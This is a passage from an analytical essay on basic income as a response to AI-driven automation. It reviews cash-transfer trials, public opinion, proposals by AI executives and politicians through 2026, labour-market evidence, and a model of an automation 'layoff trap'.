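The non-profit OpenResearch organised the American trial. The payments raised recipients' average household income, which was about $29,900 before the trial, by about 40 percent. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, combined surveys that at least 96 percent of participants answered with state wage records and diaries that people kept on their phones.

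Recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, worked one to two hours a week less, and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. These figures come from the September 2025 revision. The first version, in July 2024, put the fall in earnings at $1,500 and in participation at 2 points. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did. For each extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. A household that received $11,400 a year more than a comparison household therefore had about $3,300 less in other income and ended up about $8,100 better off.

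Philippe Van Parijs and others had hoped that people with a secure income would hold out for better jobs, retrain or start businesses. Unemployed recipients took 0.8 months longer to find a job, on top of an average of 7.8 months. But the jobs they found were no better, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small improvements. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but did not start more businesses. Some younger recipients may have studied more. Recipients spent the largest share of the time they gained on leisure.

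Their wellbeing improved in the first year and then fell back to the level of the comparison group.

These results are much better evidence of how people respond to money than of how they would fare in a shortage of jobs. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that 58 percent of recipients had jobs when they enrolled, during the pandemic, and 72 percent had them by the end. In the comparison group, the share rose from 59 to 74 percent. Employers in both states were rehiring, so recipients who chose not to take a job could usually have found one.

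### Germany: workers who lived alone

In Germany the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") raised the money for a cash trial from small donors, and more than two million people applied. The researchers accepted only people with a net income between €1,100 and €2,600 a month and excluded anyone receiving long-term unemployment benefits. About 94 percent of participants were already working.

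*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found the same employment rate among basic income recipients and the comparison group, and ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, though this difference may have been due to chance. They paid about €90 a month less in tax and social insurance, equal to 7.5 percent of the basic income payment. They were no more likely than the comparison group to move to a new employer.

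The effects on wellbeing were much larger than in America. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, report that mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.43, enough to move an average person to about the 62nd percentile of the comparison group for mental health and the 66th for life satisfaction. In a version updated in March 2026, about nine-tenths of the gain remained 18 months after the last payment. Recipients had saved about a third of the money. They also slept longer and saw more of their friends.

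The American trial's researchers had ruled out a lasting gain in mental health even a tenth that size. Bohmann and colleagues think the difference may come from control over the money. Their recipients lived alone and could spend it as they liked, whereas American recipients lived in households of three on average. Germany's health insurance and welfare system may also have helped. Both explanations are guesses, since neither trial varied household size or the welfare system, and the German trial had only 107 recipients.

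More important for the automation argument, the Germans received the money on top of a job. Bohmann and colleagues say that staying in work probably supported the gains. The trial shows what €1,200 a month does for a single employee who is short of money, but a designer whose work AI has taken over is in a very different position.

### The smaller American pilots

American cities and charities ran many more trials. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a paper from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Thirty were randomised and reported effects on employment, and on average these raised the share of recipients with jobs by 0.8 percentage points. The four largest, including the trial in Texas and Illinois, lowered it by an average of 3.2 points.

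The larger trials deserve more weight. Half of the thirty trials paid 151 people or fewer. With about 150 people in each group and half of them employed, chance alone can easily produce an 11-point difference in employment in either direction, and the results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. The pilots whose records allow a count also lost track of 37 percent of their participants on average, and even the largest, in Los Angeles, lost contact with 55 percent of its sample.

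The large pilots show a modest reduction in work, similar to the one in Texas and Illinois. Advocates who say the pilots prove that people work more when they get cash are relying on the small ones. All thirty pilots ran at least partly during the pandemic or the high inflation that followed, when the government was also sending out cheques.

Silicon Valley's interest in basic income grew again with generative AI. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) interviewed Eli Tan of The New York Times, who had spent a year with recipients in San Francisco Bay Area pilots that received funding from Google. The recipients got about $1,300 a month for a year. One mother of a toddler, who was also in community college, used the money to support her mother and sister after a death in the family. Others took their children to an amusement park for the first time or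 ordered what they liked in a restaurant. Tan thought such things "kind of made all the difference" to people's lives. The stories are good evidence that a poor family can use $1,300 a month, but not evidence about job loss from AI, which was the funders' worry and not the recipients' situation.

### What temporary payments leave open

None of these trials selected people because a machine had taken their jobs, and all of them ended after a few years. The American researchers repeatedly reminded recipients when the money would stop. A displaced worker's loss can last for decades, but a short payment barely changes what a person can afford over a lifetime. Three years at $1,000 a month comes to $36,000. The same payment from age 30 to 65 comes to $420,000, and someone who could count on that might well work less or retrain for longer.

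The trials were also too small to affect anyone but the recipients. The German trial had 107 recipients in a country of over 80 million, so employers had no reason to change wages or hiring, and Bernhard and colleagues say that the effects of a larger scheme are harder to predict. Demand for labour did not fall while the trials ran, which was also the main limitation of the experiments in Seattle and Denver. Recipients chose to work between zero and two hours a week less, which should reassure those who expect them to stop working altogether.

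### Whether money can replace a job

Separate research follows people who have lost or left their jobs, whatever the reason. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by four Google DeepMind researchers, compares the unemployed with retirees, lottery winners, spouses who depend on a partner's income, and citizens of Gulf states who hold well-paid government jobs.

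Losing a job does harm beyond the lost pay. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79 percent more likely to die that year than they would otherwise have been, and still 11 percent more likely twenty years later. The usual explanation comes from the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who argued that a job also provides a timetable, company, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. People seem to value these things, since between 85 and 89 percent of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies went on working.

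Retirees lose the same things as unemployed people but mostly do well. About 70 percent retire with little effect on their wellbeing, and another 25 percent see it dip and then recover. Chan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to choice, since people forced into retirement fare more like the unemployed. Social expectations matter too. British research found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are also out of work. The shame might therefore fade if machines displaced nearly everyone, but probably not if they displaced one worker in ten.

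The review concludes that purely material measures such as basic income are "valuable but highly insufficient", but its own evidence gives money a larger role. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain predicted distress better than the loss of status, routine or purpose did. Depression rose almost four times as much after plant closures in the United States as in Europe, where safety nets are stronger. In American states, more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk. The reviewers also deliberately left out the basic income trials, so the review does not address why German recipients felt a stronger sense of purpose. Lottery winners who keep their jobs show that people like work when they can get it, but their behaviour is not evidence of what would help people who can't.

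The most direct evidence on supplying the missing part comes from Marienthal, Austria, where Jahoda and her colleagues had studied the unemployed after a textile factory closed around 1930. From 2020 to 2024, a pilot there guaranteed a job to residents who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Maximilian Kasy, who also worked on the German trial, and Lukas Lehner report in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) that nearly everyone offered a job took it and that long-term unemployment almost disappeared. Participants had much more structure to their days, more social contact and more recognition from others. The net cost to the state was about €220 a month for each participant, whose income rose by €153.

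Kasy and Lehner support both cash and jobs. They would give everyone an income floor, for security and the freedom to turn down a bad employer, and guarantee jobs to the long-term unemployed. The two studies cannot be compared directly, because the German one excluded the people the Austrian one served. But a worker whom automation has kept out of work for a year more closely resembles the Austrian participants than the German ones.

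### Do workers at risk want a basic income?

Some advocates expect basic income to gain the political support it lacks as machines threaten more jobs and more voters want an income that does not depend on having one. Political scientists have tested this by comparing the opinions of people in occupations with different estimated risks of automation.

Thewissen and Rueda's "Automation and the Welfare State" (2019) used surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. Workers whose jobs consisted largely of routine tasks, and so were at greater risk from automation, were more in favour of the government reducing income differences. The link was stronger among the better paid, who had more to lose, so this support looks like a demand for insurance.

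The link between automation risk and support for redistribution does not extend to basic income. In 2016 the European Social Survey asked about 44,000 people in 23 countries about a scheme that would pay everyone enough for essential living costs, replace many other benefits and be funded from taxes. Busemeyer and Sahm, in "Social Investment, Redistribution or Basic Income?" (2022), found that people at higher risk of automation were again more supportive of redistribution and less supportive of spending on education and training, but no more or less likely to support a basic income. Dermont and Weisstanner (2020) used the same survey and also found no link between automation risk and support for basic income. With so many respondents, a strong link would have been hard to miss. Country mattered far more, with support ranging from about a third in Norway to about 80 percent in Lithuania.

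The insurance motive may explain the result. A bookkeeper on a good salary who fears for her job wants to replace that salary, and a flat payment would replace little of it. The wording may also have put her off, since the scheme would have ended benefits she had paid for. Both reasons would still apply if the risk were greater. However, the surveys scored risk mainly by how routine a job was, and they came before generative AI, which is better than earlier software at some of the writing and programming that those scores treated as safe. Software engineers may react to the risk differently from machine operators.

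Telling people about automation doesn't seem to change their views on welfare policy. In three experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave American workers information about automation. They became more convinced that it threatened jobs, but their policy views stayed the same.

Polls show the same gap between worry about automation and support for basic income. In 2017, 48 percent of Americans told Gallup and Northeastern University that they favoured a basic income for workers displaced by AI. In 2019 the figure was 43 percent, compared with more than 75 percent in Britain. The Pew Research Center found in 2020 that 45 percent favoured $1,000 a month for every adult. By August 2025, 71 percent of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a recent American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67 percent said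 that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, so people who worry about job losses may want the government to protect jobs instead.

Finland's basic income trial received wide press coverage and broadly positive reports from recipients. *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* (Kangas, Jauhiainen and colleagues, 2020) found that 46 percent of Finns agreed, fully or partly, that the country should introduce a basic income. Support in a referendum may be lower. In Switzerland, about 35 percent of respondents backed a basic income in the 2016 survey, but only 23 percent of voters had done so in a referendum a few months before the survey began.

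## Generative AI and the proposals for sharing its gains, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The heads of companies that build generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) soon became the most prominent advocates so far of the automation argument for basic income. They know far more about their machines than Robert Theobald could have known about the computers of 1963, but they also profit when investors and customers believe those machines can replace workers.

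The revival of interest in basic income took a few years. In March 2025 Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, noticed that none of her students had mentioned basic income in a class on AI and work, although it used to be their favourite topic. *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (Bryson, 2025) quotes a colleague who thought the movement had lost momentum. A year later, the world's richest man was supporting basic income.

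### Musk's cheques and Amodei's conditions

Elon Musk told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in November 2023 that AI would eventually be able to do every job and that people would then have a "universal high income". At Davos in January 2026 he called AI and robotics the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living (Rogelberg 2026, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*). On 17 April he proposed providing a universal high income through federal cheques, in a post reprinted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*. He wrote that the cheques were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI and would not cause inflation, because robots would produce goods much faster than the money supply grew. He did not specify an amount, a tax or a starting date.

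Whether prices would stay stable depends on how fast output grows. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, by the government's revised estimate. That adds about $1.4 trillion of goods and services a year, or roughly $5,100 for each adult. If the government paid for the cheques with new money and people spent it within the year, more than that amount would push up prices. A smaller sum would too if workers and owners were also spending more. A cheque of $60,000, close to a typical full-time salary, would require output to grow by half in the first year. Robots also can't make more land in popular cities. Taxing the owners of the machines would avoid much of the problem, but Musk did not propose a tax.

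Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* and wants governments to try to prevent it. He recommends better statistics on the jobs that AI displaces, and then incentives to keep people in work, such as wage insurance, tax breaks for firms that avoid layoffs, and training grants. He thinks a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support only if AI "permanently drives down the demand for labor". The forms of support he mentions include a basic income, which taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund, and universal capital accounts, which give people investments instead of cash.

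Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) opens by reporting that Amodei "called on governments" to tax AI companies for a basic income, and gives his condition only two paragraphs later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) is closer to his text, listing basic income as a possibility after wage insurance and retention incentives. The taxes he chose would miss some gains, because owners in the United States pay capital gains tax only when they sell. A founder who kept shares in an AI company would pay nothing on their growth.

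Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework that the company published with the essay, ties each measure to a rate of unemployment:

- At about 5 percent, the government would offer wage insurance, training grants and easier occupational licensing, and let publicly supported capital accounts hold stakes in AI companies.
- At about 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance and add relief for basic needs and support for particular industries. It might also pay firms to introduce AI more gradually.
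- At unprecedented levels, it would need new taxes and ways to replace the income of much of the workforce, which "might include basic income", public wealth funds or shares in companies.

Anthropic is least certain about the last stage. It also promised $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme for people early in their careers.

Amodei considers the need for meaning and purpose "ultimately more important" than the need for money, and does not think policy can address it directly. He therefore treats basic income as a fallback that gives society time to work out what people will do.

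### Altman's move from cash to ownership

Sam Altman, whose worries about AI had led to the cash trial in Texas and Illinois, has since become less enthusiastic about cash. On a podcast in May 2024, quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, he suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a share of the computing power behind a future AI model and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. In April 2026 OpenAI, which he runs, proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in growth from AI. Late that month he told The Atlantic that he no longer believed in basic income "as much as I once did". JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* quotes him as "much more interested" in collective ownership.

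Altman makes the fair-shares version of the automation argument, and his reasons have less to do with unemployment than Musk's. According to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*, he objects to cash because it would not deal with inequality and the concentration of wealth. He has also described himself as "not a long-term jobs doomer" and expects people to invent new roles, according to Fortune (2026).

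A slice of computing power would be an unreliable income. Fortune also reports that Altman pictures AI sold as a utility, like water or electricity. If AI becomes that cheap, a slice will sell for too little to pay the rent. If it stays scarce and expensive, the slice will be worth more, but mostly to people who can wait for a good price. Company shares have a related weakness, since people short of money tend to sell early. A public fund that keeps the shares and pays out a dividend avoids this, and Louis Kelso's 1960s plan to make workers shareholders had a somewhat similar aim.

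American politicians have taken up the idea of public ownership. In June 2026 President Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, which he said would become "very rich" as a result (Fortune 2026). A week later Senator Bernie Sanders proposed paying people $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies, according to a Fortune headline. Paying everyone that amount, about $83 a month, would cost about $340 billion a year. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value annually would need $8.5 trillion to cover this, roughly four times the size of Norway's oil fund.

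Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress, described his "AI Dividend" in a debate published by Semafor in April 2026. It would make cash payments funded by government stakes in the leading AI firms and a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and companies charge for. The payments would begin automatically when the economy met certain conditions. Bores argued that AI companies had built their wealth on "our data, our ideas, our work". He also wanted to end tax rules that favour spending on AI over wages.

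| Proposal | What people would get | When | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2026 | A "high" income by federal cheque | In response to unemployment from AI | Not stated |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Long-term income support, possibly a basic income | If demand for labour falls permanently | Taxes on relevant companies or capital gains |
| Altman, 2024–26 | A stake in computing power or companies | No stated condition | The assets themselves |
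| Bores, April 2026 | Direct payments | On economic triggers | Token tax and government shareholdings |
| Sanders, June 2026 | $1,000 a year | No stated trigger | Government stake in AI companies |

Of these, only Musk's is clearly a cash payment to everyone, and his is the least developed.

### Ministers in Britain and Germany

Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister and a former technology investor, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the country would have to think about how to "soft-land those industries that go away". He suggested "some sort of UBI" together with lifelong learning to help people retrain. He had earlier suggested a tax on technology companies to pay for a basic income. Rogelberg reports that the government was weighing a basic income, but Stockwood's quoted remarks are only his own tentative thoughts.

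In Germany the idea came up at the chancellor's press conference. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said in March 2026 that a basic income could be part of the answer to disruption from AI. In the same remarks, reported by osna.fm, he warned that people could not stay at home watching videos endlessly "without going mad". By October he had dropped the term "unconditional basic income" as too loaded, but he told the newspaper Tagesspiegel that he would still look closely at the concept. According to the news agency report *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*, he wanted to tax the very high revenue from AI and spend the money on retraining and rebuilding the labour market.

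Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, was asked on 2 November whether the country would need a basic income if AI destroyed jobs. He said he had always been somewhat reserved about the idea and saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about "many of these aspects" in the coming years. The headline of the Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) presented this as a hint of sympathy, mainly because his party usually rejects basic income. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work* on BIEN's website, goes further than both the headline and Merz's reported words, saying he acknowledged that basic income "deserves serious consideration".

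Official forecasts gave little reason for such a payment. The day after Merz spoke, the government and the Federal Employment Agency rejected warnings of mass job losses, according to *Regierung und BA sehen Job-Chancen durch KI* (2026). Andrea Nahles, who heads the agency, told the newspaper Handelsblatt that AI would eliminate about 800,000 German jobs in 15 years and create a similar number, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya’da yapay zekanın 15 yılda 800 bin işi değiştirmesi bekleniyor*. The eliminated jobs would be under 2 percent of the country's roughly 46 million.

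German employers were more pessimistic about the balance of gains and losses. In a survey for ifo's *A Quarter of Companies in Germany Expect Job Cuts Due to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 27.1 percent of companies expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years and only 5.2 percent expected extra jobs. The companies that expected cuts put them at about 8 percent of their staff on average. If all companies were the same size, that would be about 2 percent of jobs, similar to Nahles's figure but in a third of the time. The survey leaves out jobs at firms that do not exist yet.

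### Paying before the jobs are gone

Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against Bores. Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, called it fruitless to debate an unaffordable new entitlement "to solve a labor-market apocalypse we haven’t yet seen". He put the cost of paying every American $1,000 a month at $3.7 trillion a year, a gross figure equal to half the federal budget. He also pointed out that recipients in American trials worked less and showed little lasting improvement in mental health, although recipients in the German trial did show lasting improvement.

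Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that Musk's remedy would produce the joblessness it was meant to relieve. Machines have taken over tasks for about 300 years while the number of jobs has grown, and the magazine expected the same of AI. Its example was translation, which AI has done well for some time. In 2023 the journalist Timothy Lee found that prices had fallen and customers were ordering more translations. Some translators had specialized in legal or medical texts, some used AI to work faster, and others had left the trade. Reason argued that if people have to find new occupations in this way, a government should not pay them to stay at home just as the old jobs disappear.

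Both critics rely on comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain by specializing in whatever they give up least to do, even if a machine is better at everything. The principle implies that people will still have work to do, but it doesn't guarantee them any minimum level of pay. If a machine can summarize a contract for 50 cents, a person will earn more than that for the same summary only from a client who wants a human to write it. Reason predicts that there will be many such clients because people value human contact.

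Bores replied to the charge of haste by calling the dividend an "insurance policy". He thought the country should set it up now, because recovering the money would be harder once a few companies had replaced many workers and captured the gains. The economist Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania gave Rogelberg a similar argument for acting early. Nobody yet knows who will win and lose from AI, she said, but those who benefit may later ask why they should pay for other people's problems. She also thought a tax on AI would slow its adoption and give workers time to find other jobs.

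Bourne's objection is strong against starting full payments today but weaker against a law like Bores's, which would cost little until a trigger was met, though the token tax might slow useful investment in the meantime. But a later Congress could repeal such a law as easily as any other. Bryson worries about people depending on the government in this way. She suspects that technologists like basic income partly because a government that can't afford to keep everyone alive "can just cut off the spigot". She thinks a job offers more security because other people depend on the worker. That security disappears if employers no longer depend on workers, which is the case the technologists have in mind.

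### Ownership and services instead of payments

Critics on the left are more willing to believe the forecasts. The anthropologist Jason Hickel wrote in December 2026 that basic income was "an absolutely unacceptable" answer to mass unemployment from AI. Hickel (2026) argues that AI embodies all published human creation, so it belongs to everybody. In his view, letting companies own it and pay everyone else a subsistence income would strip workers of their remaining bargaining power just when their claim to own it was clearest. He wants AI to be collectively owned and democratically managed. He cites the anarchist Peter Kropotkin, who wrote in the nineteenth century that every invention is common property because it builds on the work of thousands.

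Hickel and Bores both argue that AI draws on what everyone has contributed, an idea similar to C. H. Douglas's "cultural inheritance". Douglas and Bores conclude that people should receive a dividend, while Hickel concludes that the public should have control. A dividend can replace lost wages, but it does not give recipients any say over what companies build or whom they employ. Hickel does not explain in his post, however, how people would get money to live on under public ownership once they had no wages. A publicly owned AI company would still have to pay out its profits or provide services, and equal cash payments to everyone would be a basic income.

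Other writers on the left would accept payments if governments controlled them. Nicolle Weeks, writing about Altman's and Musk's schemes, argues that compute credits from private companies would make citizens dependent on corporations, and wants legislation and progressive taxes instead. Höfgen (2026), in *Automatisierung und Mehrwert*, a column in the left-wing German daily taz, asks why governments do not tax the productivity gains from robots for everyone's benefit. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, lists three options: childcare, elder care and health care funded by wealth taxes; a fund that owns half of all AI shares and pays a yearly dividend; or a basic income funded by high taxes on corporate profits. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes him asking where the political will for any of them would come from. Part of his answer is the old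 purchasing-power argument that AI companies will need customers with enough money to buy what AI makes.

### Three views of AI and jobs

Experts disagree about the premise all these proposals share. Tawil (2026) sorts these experts into the alarmed, the patient and the excited in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank.

People alarmed about AI expect it to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about ten years. They believe it will soon do most of the tasks in office jobs, that employers will adopt it quickly because it is cheap, and that new jobs will not make up the loss. Amodei, who belongs to this group, has said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Tawil illustrates the last step with a shop that installs four checkout machines and keeps one of its four cashiers to watch them. Productivity rises, but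 the other three jobs disappear unless customers buy much more.

A more patient group expects similar changes to take several decades. They point to limits on what AI can do, how reliably it does it, and how fast organizations can adapt. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, someone may still have to check all of its work. Factories took more than forty years to reorganize around electricity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" for such reasons, and Daron Acemoglu also belongs to this group.

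Optimists expect AI to create more work than it destroys. They argue that cheaper services may sell in much greater quantities, that people who save money on them will spend it on things like care and hospitality, and that new kinds of business will start. Some, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, trust markets to bring this about. Others, including David Autor, call it only a possibility that depends on how employers use AI and whether workers learn new skills.

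Tests of AI at work have supported both those alarmed about automation and those who expect its effects to come slowly. On GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI drew from 44 occupations, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than a professional's in 83 percent of cases. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take a person several days, the best system matched human quality on only 4.17 percent of projects. The tests differ in how much of a job the AI has to do. Both results date from March 2026, and developers have released much stronger models since, so those who expect slow effects now have a stronger argument in slow adoption than in weak capabilities.

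Basic income is urgent only under the alarmed view. Tawil thinks supporters of all three views could agree on collecting better data and on testing wage insurance and short training courses, but does not include basic income among these measures.

### The record to the end of 2026

The best evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment using payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers. In the November 2025 version of the study, which Tawil summarizes, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment held up among older workers and in less exposed occupations.

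The 16 percent decline is relative to employment in other jobs. If employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 92 while employment in other jobs rose from 100 to 110, the relative decline would be about 16 percent, although only 8 in 100 exposed jobs had gone. Interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The researchers compared workers within the same firms to rule out causes that affect a whole company, but a firm may cut its junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI.

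Bourne reports that Anthropic's own labour-market research also found slower hiring of younger workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no rise in unemployment. Anthropic sells the product it is studying, though this finding is less dramatic than its chief executive's forecasts. The two studies suggest that employers have mostly left junior posts unfilled rather than dismissed staff. That would explain why the effect barely shows in unemployment figures, since a graduate who stays at university or takes a job in a café does not count as unemployed.

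Danish evidence is more reassuring. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on either up to 2024. Most of the growth in AI agents that carry out whole tasks came later.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are harder to interpret. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas tracks the job cuts that American companies announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 87,000 cuts in the first five months of 2026, according to The Meridian's *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (2026). That is about 17,000 a month, while American employers lay off or discharge some 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The count misses cuts that nobody announces and posts that companies leave empty. It also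 includes any layoffs that a company preferred to blame on AI rather than on falling sales. Some companies do the reverse. Amazon said that the 30,000 corporate job cuts it announced between October 2025 and January 2026 were not about AI.

Rogelberg also cites a Morgan Stanley report of an 8 percent net job loss from AI in Britain over twelve months. That figure describes the companies in the bank's survey. It cannot apply to all British jobs, because 8 percent of them would be about 2.7 million, more than the country's total number of unemployed.

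Alarmed and patient observers come closest to agreeing about customer service. Tawil writes that even many of the patient ones accept that the number of customer service representatives will probably fall significantly within fifteen years, as typists and lift operators disappeared. Telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation in the 1930s struggled to find new ones, so a gradual decline can still be hard on the workers affected.

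The American economy as a whole has no shortage of jobs. Unemployment was about 3.6 percent when ChatGPT appeared, 4.3 percent in the spring of 2026 and 4.0 percent in November. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that month that output per hour in non-farm businesses had risen 2.1 percent in a year, close to the average since 1947. Productivity was growing by more than 3.5 percent a year when the Triple Revolution committee announced the arrival of cybernation. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale and producing the abundance Musk describes, unemployment and productivity growth should both have risen much more.

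People who want the gains from AI shared out care more about labour's share of national income than about unemployment. But that share has been falling unevenly since about 1970, so it is a poor measure of AI's effects. A further shift of income from workers to owners would also have to be large to pay for a basic income. One percentage point of national income is about $320 billion, or close to $1,200 a year for each American adult. To pay each adult $1,000 a month from the shift alone, labour's share would have to fall by about ten points and the government would have to collect all of the income that moved to owners.

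These figures matter for any plan that starts payments when an economic measure crosses a threshold. Anthropic's first stage begins at about 5 percent unemployment. The current US rate is below that, although the average since 1948 is above it. US unemployment reached 10 percent in 1982, 2009 and 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, so an unemployment trigger would also have started payments in recessions and a pandemic. A trigger based on the labour share could respond to a decline that began long before AI. Anthropic advises governments to watch the labour share, wages and underemployment as well as unemployment, because people may keep their jobs while their pay and security decline. Bores did not say in the Semafor debate which measures would start his dividend.

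## Models of an economy that needs little human work, 2022 to 2026

Nobody can yet observe a basic income in an economy that needs little human work, so several economists have built mathematical models of such an economy. The models assume that jobs disappear, so they cannot show that this will happen. They can help show whether cash payments would then do what advocates expect, and whether a government could still raise the money.

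### How the layoff trap works

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, models one industry with N identical firms. People do all the work at first. Each firm then chooses α, the share of its tasks to give to AI, which produces the same output as a person. Firms sell all their output at the price customers' total spending will support, and they share the sales equally. The table gives the other symbols, with illustrative numbers.

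| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage for one task | 1.00 |
| c | Cost of doing the task with AI | 0.60 |
| s | Saving per automated task, w − c | 0.40 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the industry's goods | 0.50 |
| η | Share of lost pay that laid-off workers recover from new jobs or benefits | 0.60 |
| ℓ | Sales the industry loses per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | 0.20 |
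| k | How steeply the cost of fitting AI into the work rises | 1 |
| N | Number of firms | 10 |

Suppose a firm automates one more task. It saves 0.40 in costs. The worker it lays off ends up 0.40 poorer and would have spent half of that on the industry's goods, so the industry loses 0.20 of sales. Ten firms share this loss, and the firm that caused it bears only 0.02. The firm also has to fit the AI into its work, which gets harder with each task because firms start with the easiest ones. Its gain from one more task is therefore

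s − ℓ/N − kα

The firm keeps automating until this gain reaches zero, at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k, which is 38 percent of its tasks in the example. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of 0.20 and stop at α = (s − ℓ)/k, which is 20 percent. Foresight does not change a firm's decision, because the other firms' choices do not appear in the formula, so 38 percent is its best choice whatever its rivals do.

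Owners and workers are both worse off at 38 percent automation than at 20 percent. Each firm's profit rises by 2 percent of its original wage bill at 20 percent automation, but by only 0.4 percent at 38 percent. Workers' total income falls to 92 percent of its old level in the first case and to 85 percent in the second. If AI saved only 0.15 per task, the firms' combined profit would be highest with no automation. Deciding separately, they would still automate 13 percent of their tasks, and each would earn less than before.

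### What would change the firms' choice

A basic income raises each firm's sales by the same amount however many tasks the firm automates, so it doesn't affect that choice, and firms still automate 38 percent of tasks. If new firms can join the industry, a basic income may make matters slightly worse, because higher sales attract competitors and each firm then bears less of the damage it does. With 20 firms, the share of tasks automated would be 39 percent.

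Payments that go only to laid-off workers, such as wage insurance, do enter the formula, because they raise η. If they raised the share of lost pay that workers recover from 60 to 80 percent, ℓ would fall to 0.10. The firms would then choose 39 percent if they decided separately and 30 percent if they decided together. The gap would halve because each layoff would do less harm to everyone else, but the firms would not lay off fewer people.

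A proportional tax on profits also leaves firms' choice of how much to automate unchanged, since the level of automation that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it. Profit-sharing has a small effect. If every firm had to give its workers half of its profits, automation would fall only from 38 to about 37 percent.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation itself would fully correct the firms' choice. The right rate is the loss a firm imposes on its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.18 per task in the example. The saving per task then falls from 0.40 to 0.22, and the firms automate 20 percent of their tasks. The revenue would cover 45 percent of the pay laid-off workers had not recovered. To collect the tax, a government would have to measure how many tasks each firm had automated, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records. It would also have to stop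 firms from moving the work abroad.

### The assumptions behind the trap

Unlike C. H. Douglas's gap, the result depends on laid-off workers losing income that nobody else spends in the industry. If they recovered all their pay, the gap would vanish, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's goods. This matters less than it seems, because firms would still automate 36 percent of their tasks if owners spent half their profits there.

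The claim that the trap is pure waste is harder to defend. Output in the model does not fall when firms automate. The firms sell the same goods at a lower price, so customers whose income comes from elsewhere get more for their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up wages and profits in money terms and leave out what those customers gain. They concede that their measure similarly understates what people can consume in a version of the model where AI produces more than a person does.

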